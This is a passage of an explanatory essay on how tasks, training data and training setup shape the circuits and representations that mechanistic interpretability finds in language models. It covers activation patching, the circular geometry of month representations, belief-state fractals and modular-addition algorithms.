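# How tasks and training data shape the circuits found in language models

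## What a circuit is and what can shape it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. What it computes depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network predicts a large body of text well. Engineers choose the procedure and the text, but they do not choose the resulting computation and mostly do not know what it is. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify that computation by studying the network's internals, and much of the work involves finding circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who report it, carries out a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or supplying the right name at the end of a sentence.

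Several things can shape a circuit. The task may allow only a few solutions. Some regularity in the training text may have made one solution easier to learn than another, or the architecture may favour it. The circuit's shape may also come from the researcher's choice of prompts and of the cut-off for including components. A circuit diagram looks much the same in each case, so the diagram alone cannot show which of these shaped the circuit.

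### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. The embedding is the first content of the residual stream, a running vector at every position in the text, to which each later component adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer of the network as two additions:

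h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, Attn is the layer's attention heads taken together, and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron. The notation omits normalisation, a rescaling step. Components only add to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. This makes circuit research feasible, because a researcher can change one term of the sum and see how the output changes.

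Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, divides its attention among those positions according to how well they match, and adds a transformed mix of their values to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Researchers usually measure how strongly a model favours one answer over another by the difference between the two answers' logits.

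The best-known small mechanism that uses these parts is the induction head. This is an attention head that, in a sequence A B … A, attends from the second A to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if each word in "Vesna Dragan opened the letter. That evening Vesna" is one token, the head attends from the second "Vesna" to "Dragan" and raises the logit for "Dragan".

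The embedding of "Dragan" contains nothing that connects it with the "Vesna" before it, so the induction head needs another source of information to find it. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2021 interpretability researchers, studying a two-layer transformer without MLPs, traced this information to a second head in the earlier layer. This previous-token head adds some information about the preceding token to each position, so the stream at "Dragan" includes information about "Vesna". The induction head's query at the second "Vesna" then matches that information. Together the two heads form a circuit, which works whatever tokens A and B are. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the same principle holds.

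### From a task to a circuit

A patient person can nearly read the mechanism of a two-layer model off its weights, but for a model with thirty layers, researchers need a procedure. It starts with a task, meaning a relation between inputs and correct outputs. A standard task is indirect object identification, in which the model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that a task in this sense is a human concept without a formal specification. It becomes concrete only when somebody writes down examples. These examples form the discovery dataset, and the rest of the procedure depends on them.

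The researcher then treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components, such as the MLP in layer 5 or the tenth attention head in layer 6, and an edge joins two components when the later one takes the earlier one's output as part of its input. The basic tool for finding which of these matter for the task is activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation with the one from another input and measuring how the output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run processes the original prompt. The corrupt run processes a version without the relevant signal, such as the same sentence with the names changed so that "Mary" is no longer the right answer. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of the first two with a single component's activation copied from the other and lets the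 rest of the computation proceed.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" is 3.0 above that of "John" in the clean run, and replacing one head's activation with its value from the corrupt run shrinks the gap to 1.8. The head's score on this prompt is 1.2, the difference between the two gaps. This patch tests whether the answer depends on the component. A researcher can also restore one clean activation inside a corrupt run to test whether that component is enough to bring the answer back.

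Patching a single edge instead of a whole component gives a finer map at a higher price, because a model has far more edges than components. One automated method, ACDC, starts at the output and goes backwards through the graph, patching edge after edge and deleting any whose effect falls below a threshold. Each test costs a run of the model. Edge attribution patching avoids this with an approximation from calculus. It multiplies the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation on an edge by the difference between that activation in the clean and corrupt runs:

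score ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupt)

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. These scores can be inaccurate, because a first-order approximation can miss effects that are nonlinear or that depend on several edges acting together.

Researchers average each edge's score over the dataset and keep the top-ranked edges as the circuit. According to Rai and colleagues, they usually keep the smallest set that preserves a target share of the model's performance, generally 80% or more, on test prompts held out from the search. To check this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, which means overwriting those activations with zeros, averages or values from other prompts.

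The share that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. Rai and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure, here the logit difference, G is the full model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with the circuit ablated as well. If the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 2.6, then f = 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86. The subtraction matters because even an empty circuit may favour the right answer slightly, and the circuit should get no credit for that. Nothing confines f to the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that scored 3.3 would have a faithfulness of 1.11, which happens when the ablated parts were working against the right answer, and one that scored 0.1 would come out just below zero.

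A faithfulness of 0.86 is good by the standards of the field, but it is an average, so the circuit may still fail on some prompts. It also means the circuit is roughly sufficient for the behaviour, but the model may not need it. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of a behaviour. Several different circuits may also pass the same test.

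### Four influences on a reported circuit

The task, the training data, the training setup and the researcher's choices can each shape the circuit that a paper reports.

The task limits which circuits can solve it. To continue A B … A with B, a network has to bring information about an earlier position to the current one. In a transformer only attention does that, so at least one attention head must take part, whatever text the model was trained on. This constraint comes from the task and the architecture together, and it leaves open, for example, how many heads are involved and which layers they are in.

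Training data means the text or examples a model learned from, including how often things occur and occur together. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, rewards a model for predicting the next token. A model that could represent any function would score best by matching the corpus's own frequencies, which are the number of times a token follows a given context divided by the number of times the context occurs. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares these frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia models, whose weights and training text are public. For 20% of the test contexts, the two distributions were nearly identical (a total variation distance of at most 0.0056, where 1 means no overlap). For many others, they differed widely. Izzo sampled the contexts from the training text to cover many lengths and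 frequencies, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary prose. Still, the corpus evidently determines some predictions almost completely and has very little influence on others.

Part of the remainder comes from the training setup: the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), the tokenizer and the random seed. Izzo could isolate the seed because some Pythia models differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they were trained on the same text. At the smallest size tested, 70 million parameters, two such models differed from each other more, on average, than a model differed from the corpus frequencies. For the larger models in that comparison, the reverse was true, and randomness mattered less.

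Izzo also tested whether the mismatch with the corpus arises because the width of the residual stream limits which sets of predictions a transformer can express. This limit did not explain the mismatch. An approximation with the same kind of limit but no other constraints fitted the frequencies of about 84,000 contexts far better than even the largest trained model did, though whether it would do so for billions of contexts is an open question. These results concern only outputs, and two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations, so seeds may well matter more for circuits than these numbers suggest.

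After training, the researcher's choices also affect which circuit is found. If every sentence in the discovery dataset has two names, the researcher cannot learn from it what the model does with three. The kind of ablation, the output measure and the threshold can each change the result too. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore use "circuit" as an operational term, whose meaning depends on the method that produced it. They also found that a circuit's score can depend heavily on which edges are left intact during scoring. Leaving every outgoing edge of the components where the selected edges start, rather than only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

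### Three questions that run together

"Is this circuit real?" can mean at least three things: whether the reported structure takes part in the model's computation, why training produced it, or whether another model would have it. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

Interventions on a single trained model can show whether the structure takes part in the behaviour. Researchers can ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour suffers. They can then compare the result with ablating a random set of components of the same size, because any damage to the model may hurt the behaviour.

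Explaining why training produced a circuit is harder, because the final weights don't show what else could have formed. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of training dynamics, recommends treating a model as a snapshot of a process. It describes two ways to study that process: following a single training run step by step, and varying the conditions across runs to compare the results. The second method tests causes more directly, as an experiment does compared with observation, but it requires training models, which is expensive.

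Studying a model throughout training can correct an explanation that the finished model seems to support. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which models do worse than chance. At the low point, the model already copies a repeated name, which hurts its performance, while the computation that will later suppress the copying is still weak. Giving the early model the mature model's suppressor parameters moved its behaviour part of the way towards that of the mature model. Someone who studied only the final checkpoint would find a working suppressor and could easily miss that, for a while, the model copied names with little suppression.

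The universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks arrive at similar solutions, concerns whether another model would have the same circuit. A circuit shared by ten models is evidence that the task demands it only to the extent that the models' data and setups differed. If all ten learned from overlapping collections of web text, the text explains the agreement just as well. A circuit that appears with one random seed but not another may still be exactly what the first model uses.

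### Model or data

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, illustrated an older version of the problem with an ant whose path across a beach is complicated even though the ant itself may be simple. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) expresses this idea as a formula, in which behaviour is a function of rules given an environment. It then inverts the formula, so that someone who knows the rules can infer the environment from the behaviour. But someone who sees only the path can't tell how much of its shape comes from the ant and how much from the beach.

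A circuit's intricate structure often both reflects the data and belongs to the model, because training stores regularities of the text in the weights, where they remain when the text is gone. The parable may make us doubt that the structure is the model's own, but it doesn't include this kind of lasting change, since the ant is the same after it leaves the beach.

Clark's nutcrackers are a better analogy. They bury thousands of seeds and recover them months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which are related but depend much less on buried food. Injury to the relevant part of a nutcracker's brain would presumably damage this memory, but the bird has such a memory because it relies on buried seeds to get through the winter. Similarly, ablation can show that a circuit is the mechanism a model uses, while retraining on different text shows that the circuit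 would otherwise have taken another form. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how the model works and the second concerns why it came to work that way.

In some cases, the model and the data are competing explanations for a structure. If the structure appears only because of a peculiarity in the researcher's prompts, or if the same analysis finds it in a network with random weights, the claim that training put a mechanism there is doubtful.

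The standard form of the distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies this scheme to language models. It places circuits, induction heads and activation patching at the implementation level, and the training objective at the computational level. On this view, an account of which heads carry out a task is compatible with an account of what next-word prediction rewards, just as the anatomy of a wing is compatible with a theory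 of lift.

The nutcracker example comes from the most thorough attempt so far to explain language models from the top level down. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue that understanding these models requires considering the problem they learned to solve, which is next-word prediction over Internet text. The longer preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), divides that problem into a training task, a training distribution and an architecture, which are close to the influences listed above. Their "training task" is next-word prediction itself, whereas circuit researchers use "task" for something narrower that the model learned to do during training, such as indirect object identification.

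From this, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would make mistakes on rare material even where rarity should be irrelevant. They derived part of the prediction from Bayes' rule, which implies that the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a deterministic task, such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a network estimates that factor imperfectly, so several outputs remain plausible, and the result can depend on the second factor, which is how common each output is as a piece of text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem has this structure, not that a model calculates these two quantities.

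They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both current in 2023, on eleven tasks. One was decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Both models did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder, but a shift of 13 is about 60 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. Ku and colleagues report that in the counting task, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

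The contrast between the two ciphers is the most informative result, because a person who knew the general rule would handle both equally well. It is strong evidence that the statistics of text shape behaviour. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge most of the experiments' limits. They set aside the later phase of training in which models learn to follow instructions, warn that other models or versions may behave differently, and do not expect a system's goals to explain all its properties.

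For circuits, the more serious limit is that the evidence comes only from outputs. GPT-4 might have a single decoding mechanism that works better for a shift of 13, or it might have something like a memorised table for that cipher and a poor general routine for all the others. Either would produce the same scores. Telling them apart would require a model whose weights can be inspected, and learning why the model developed one rather than the other would require a way to change its training data.

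## Theory: what the training data alone predicts about representations

McCoy and colleagues used the statistics of text to predict a model's mistakes. Other researchers have used similar statistics to predict, before examining a model, how its internal vectors (its representations) will be arranged. These vectors often form recognisable shapes. In many language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The vectors for years lie along a curve, and a linear probe (a linear function trained to read a property from the vectors) can recover the latitude and longitude of cities.

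Such shapes matter for circuits because they suggest mechanisms. If the months lie on a circle, a model could work out "six months after August" by rotating halfway round it. The theories below address only whether the training text explains the circle, not whether the model actually performs the rotation.

### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle that months form in model representations to a symmetry in how often words occur near each other. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

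The theory starts from word embedding models such as word2vec, which are about the simplest language models there are. They learn one vector per word, and they learn it only from co-occurrence counts. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur within the same short window of text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The important quantity is the normalised excess

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

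which is zero when two words meet as often as chance would have it, positive when they meet more often and negative when they meet less often. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two approximates the corresponding entry of M. In 2025 Karkada and Bahri, with other co-authors, had shown what the result looks like. Each dimension of the embedding is an eigenvector of M, a list of numbers that the matrix stretches without otherwise changing. The square root of the stretch factor, or eigenvalue, sets the size of that dimension. A model with d dimensions keeps the d largest.

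If the entries for the months depend only on distance around the year, each row of the month table is the row above it shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix. All circulant matrices of a given size share eigenvectors, which are a constant vector and sines and cosines that complete one wave per cycle, two waves per cycle, and so on. The numbers in the table affect only the eigenvalues.

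Four seasons are enough to see this. Take invented scores, on an arbitrary scale, of 3 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbouring seasons and 1 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 8 in every row, so the constant pattern has eigenvalue 8. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so that pattern has eigenvalue 2, as does (0, 1, 0, −1). The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0, because 3 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 0.

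The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so only the two patterns with eigenvalue 2 can separate the seasons. Scaling each of these to length 1 and then by √2 leaves it unchanged. Spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). These four points are evenly spaced and in the right order, and they lie on a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal. Dot products recover the original scores once the constant pattern is included. It adds √2 · √2 = 2 to each one, so spring and summer get 2 + 0 = 2, and spring and autumn get 2 − 1 = 1.

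The circle dominates only if co-occurrence falls with distance, which symmetry alone does not guarantee. With a first row of (3, 1, 2, 1), where opposite seasons co-occur more than neighbours, the eigenvalues are 7, 1, 3 and 1. The circle is still there but smaller, and the strongest pattern after the constant is now the alternating one, which groups spring with autumn and summer with winter.

Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence between months decays approximately exponentially with the time between them. A pattern with n waves per cycle then has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence declines, so the slowest waves are the largest. The two largest dimensions give the circle, and the third, which completes two waves a year, bends it into a saddle that researchers compare to a Pringle crisp. Years of history don't wrap around, so the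 same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most common words of English Wikipedia, a corpus of about 2.7 billion tokens. The co-occurrence table for the months was close to circulant. They estimated the theory's free parameters, such as the rate of decay, from this table, not from any model's vectors. The predicted shapes for months and years matched both the word embeddings and the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, given prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

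The distortions in the shapes are at least as persuasive as the circle itself. A theory that attributes the shapes to the statistics of text should predict distortions wherever those statistics are lopsided, and they do occur there. In the word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle because it is also a common verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the circle's axes. In Gemma, "May" was displaced when it was the whole prompt, but in a full sentence the distortion faded from layer to layer. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of many Wikipedia articles.

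The theory correctly predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but its predicted overall scale is usually wrong. This is because its simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. The proofs also cover only word embeddings, so they don't guarantee the agreement seen in Gemma, whose training text was much broader than Wikipedia.

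### Why the circle survives the removal of its apparent cause

Months still form a circle in the embeddings after their co-occurrences with each other are erased, so the circle doesn't depend on those co-occurrences alone. Karkada and colleagues describe the erasure as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting every month–month entry to the value expected by chance and leaving the rest alone. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the correct order (again with "May" left out of the axes), and their dot products closely approximated the original values of the erased entries.

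This happens because the time of year also affects the counts of many other words, so the table contains the seasonal pattern many times over. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, N, while the erased block always has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. When N is large, erasing the block barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

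Whether the circle survives also depends partly on the width of the embedding, which is part of the training setup. In the simple version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the erasure faithfully and lose the circle. An embedding with far fewer dimensions can keep only the leading patterns, which fill in the erased entries and preserve the circle.

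The researchers checked the explanation by building embeddings from very small vocabularies. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to reproduce the circle, even with the month–month entries erased. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, the months had no clear order.

Deleting text may therefore not reveal a structure's cause. The obvious sentences may be only a small part of the evidence the model learned from, so a structure that survives their removal may still come entirely from the data. The experiment is also limited because nobody retrained a large language model on the reduced text. Deleting real sentences would be a somewhat harsher test than editing the table, because it would also remove some of the seasonal words around the months.

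### From cycles to other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifting every month by one place to the symmetries of any finite group and many continuous ones. A group is a set of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, that can be combined and undone. The paper's main result is that if a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the embeddings consist of functions that can be listed in advance using group theory.

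The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose that replacing every month with the next one leaves the table unchanged. Shifting an eigenvector by one month then gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the symmetry can only mix eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. Each family of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue breaks down into the smallest sets that the symmetry maps into themselves. These sets are called irreducible representations, and mathematicians have already catalogued them for the familiar groups. For shifts around a cycle, they are pairs of sines and cosines. For rotations of a sphere, they are the spherical harmonics, wave patterns on a globe that come in sets of three, five, seven and so on. The size of each pattern depends on the text, since the group determines only which patterns are possible.

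Storan and colleagues recovered the known circle of months from a Wikipedia sample of only 17 million tokens. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees, compared with 30 on a perfect circle. They also tested the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, a case that a simple cycle cannot describe. Moving all the chords up or down in pitch, or inverting them, left the statistics roughly unchanged. A table forced to obey this symmetry exactly accounted for 82% of the variation in the original table. The largest predicted shape was the circle of fifths, the standard map of related keys in music theory. The embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

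For their third case, Storan and colleagues reanalysed data from *Sky sphere representation in language models*. In that paper, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that stars and constellations lie on a sphere in the residual stream when the prompts are about nearness in the night sky, and asked how well co-occurrence could explain this. The data covered 188 objects in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. The first set of spherical harmonics is the sphere itself, and the activations matched it with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, against 0.12 when Storan and colleagues shuffled the objects. The activations matched the second set that the theory predicts, which has finer waves, less closely, at 0.73 against 0.17. Five of the seven models they examined had the harmonics in the predicted order.

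This case is weaker than that of the months, because Storan and colleagues looked for the symmetry in the model's activations rather than its training text, and so derived one property of the activations from another. They checked whether the similarity of two objects' vectors depends on the angle between the objects in the sky. It partly does, since the average similarity at each angle explained 49% of the variation.

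To connect the sphere to text, they went through 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated with real positions in the sky. Embeddings from those four books, which total 131,000 tokens, gave a rough sphere for 39 objects (0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects). Choosing the books this way made a sphere more likely but did not guarantee one. The general Wikipedia sample, 130 times larger, had no such correlation. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's, and Mistral's training data could easily have included that much. It is unknown whether Mistral's sphere comes from such text.

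### What a good predictor has to keep track of

A model that predicts the next token has to take account of word order, which co-occurrence counts ignore. A second theory therefore starts from the task of prediction. It comes from computational mechanics, a field that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied it to transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

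Suppose that a process with hidden states produces the text. Someone who knows the rules of the process but sees only its output cannot be sure which state it is in. The best they can do is assign a probability to each state and revise these probabilities after every token. The list of probabilities is called a belief state, and Bayes' rule gives the revision:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the current belief, written as a row. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds, for each pair of states, the probability that the process moves from the first to the second while emitting token x. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

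The main test case was a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that belongs to its state with probability 0.85, or each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer starts by assigning a probability of one third to each state. After an A, these probabilities become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, they become roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The second state is now the most likely, but its probability is lower than the 0.85 it would have after a B alone, because the observer also saw an A.

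Any belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, which theory predicts should appear inside a network trained on those sequences. Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They used linear regression to find the directions in the final residual stream that best matched the true beliefs, and the activations along those directions reproduced the fractal in considerable detail.

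Regression can make a theory look better supported than it is, because the researcher chooses the target shape. The controls address this reasonably well. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression collapsed everything to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences still worked on the other 80%. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, so it was not built into the architecture from the start.

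A network trained only to predict the next token benefits from keeping all this information, because two histories can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. A model that merges such histories will predict the later tokens less well. A test of this used a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's vectors matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

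However, this held only for the activations of all layers combined, because no single layer contained the whole geometry. The theory predicted which information the network would hold but not where, which is mainly what a description of a circuit has to explain.

A transformer can predict optimally without representing its beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues point to one with hand-set weights that predicts the bit process perfectly, though its belief states are not linearly represented. So the data explain why the information is present, but its linear form must be partly due to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training. The experiments were also tiny, with at most five hidden states. For natural language, the space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold it only in compressed form.

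### How attention distorts the predicted geometry

Bayesian updating is sequential, because each new belief depends on the one before. Attention works differently. It adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. A single attention layer therefore cannot carry out the update exactly, and Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what it could do instead. Their formula for the constrained belief at position d is

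r = Pr(S_d) + Σₛ [Pr(S_d | Zₛ) − Pr(S_d)]

where S_d is the hidden state at position d and Zₛ is the token at position s. It starts from what an observer would believe with no evidence and adds, for each token so far, the correction that this token would justify if it were the only one.

For the sequence A B in the example above, the sum is about (0.51, 0.63, −0.14). The numbers add up to 1, but one is negative, so they can't be probabilities. The true belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Some later component has to correct the difference.

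Piotrowski and colleagues found that in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3, the residual stream after attention contains a fractal that resembles the one the additive formula predicts and differs visibly from the Bayesian one. The MLP layer then stretches and compresses this fractal into the Bayesian one.

The theory also predicts that a token's influence in the attention head should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In a version with x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and the trained head's attention weights declined at about that rate. When x is greater than a third, the factor is negative, so a token's influence should change sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail here, and models with one head did perform worse. In models with two heads, the heads learned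 to write in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern.

This result comes closer to predicting a circuit than any other in this line of work. It uses the data and the architecture together to predict how many heads the network needs and what each will do. The data alone would have predicted only the final fractal. The additive formula fits best when a state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. It fits progressively worse outside that range, which includes the example's probability of 0.85. There is no comparable formula for the MLP's part, and the result covers only one family of artificial processes.

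### Whether the model computes with the predicted shape

A successful prediction of this kind explains why a structure is in the network, but does not show that the network uses it in its computations. Shai and colleagues say they did not test for a circuit that performs Bayesian updates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich wonder what the sky sphere is for, since the models have far more accurate information about the stars' coordinates than the sphere contains.

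*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, answers questions about months, such as "what month is six months after August?" Small networks trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) use circular representations to compute. Llama also represents the months in a circle, so the natural guess was that it answers by rotating around that circle.

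The researchers first located the step at which the model combines the month with the number. They used a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of the residual stream encoding one input, such as the starting month. Patching the last token of the question before the layer 18 MLP changed the answer as expected more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, the success rate dropped by about 80 percentage points, so the model had evidently begun to use the month there. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The circle was present throughout at the word "August", but the model does not compute the sum at that position.

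In layer 18, the model computes an ordinary sum. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. This kind of transfer produced the predicted sum, or a variant such as 114, in over 60% of trials and never produced a month. Copying activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Layer 18 often contained the correct sum even when the model's final answer was wrong. For questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activations into an addition problem produced the correct total in 63% of trials.

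Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. All 16 neurons identified for the month questions were among them. They respond periodically to the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, but none has a period of 12. Many models represent numbers with periodic features like these.

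The co-occurrence theory explains the circle of months well, but the circle is a poor guide to how Llama adds months. Llama uses base-10 addition, which the statistics of month names gave no reason to expect. It seems to reuse a routine that it has for ordinary arithmetic. Llama fails at explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, even though these are the cycle lengths in the questions about days, months and hours.

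The model might still use the circle to convert "August" to 8 or 14 to "February". Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it makes either conversion. The circle is present at the word "August" when the first conversion would begin, and it appears at the last token just after the sum does. The study also covered only one model and only questions that count forwards.

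## Modular addition: one problem, several circuits

Llama learned its addition routine from an enormous mixture of text, so it is hard to tell how much of that routine the problem itself required. A small network trained on a single task makes a cleaner test. The usual task is modular addition, (a + b) mod p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. Each number from 0 to p − 1, including each answer, is a single token, and nothing marks the tokens as numbers. With p = 59, there are 59² = 3,481 possible pairs. Researchers typically train on a random 80% or 90% of them and test on the rest.

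In this setting, the training data have almost no influence separate from the task. Every pair is equally common, so the task determines all the statistics of the data except for the random choice of which pairs to hold out. If two such networks really have different circuits, the difference comes from the training setup.

A lookup table would fit the training pairs, and the networks often start by memorising them. Accuracy on the held-out pairs stays poor for a long time and then rises abruptly, a pattern researchers call grokking. The circuits described below were found in networks after that rise.

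### The Clock algorithm

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and found that it computed the sum using angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the Clock algorithm.

The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, so its vector is (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)). The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes round the circle before it returns to its start. The network then turns the vectors for a and b into the vector for the sum of their angles. This takes multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the formula for the sine is similar. Attention can supply the multiplication, since a head multiplies its attention weights by the values it reads. Finally, the network takes the dot product of the result with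 a stored vector for each candidate answer c, which gives

logit(c) ∝ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are arranged as on an ordinary clock face, with 5 at 150° and 9 at 270°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

When p is large, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With p = 59 and k = 17, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 7 too high scores 0.994, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. At frequencies 3 and 44, the same wrong answer scores only −0.62 and 0.19. Summed over all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and this wrong one scores 0.56. Most trained networks combine a handful of frequencies in this way.

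### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with fixed attention, in which every head gives all positions equal weight. Such a head can only average the two inputs, not multiply them. The network still learned the task, and its embeddings still formed circles, but it used the circles differently.

The midpoint between the vectors for a and b is

cos(πk(a − b)/p) · (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

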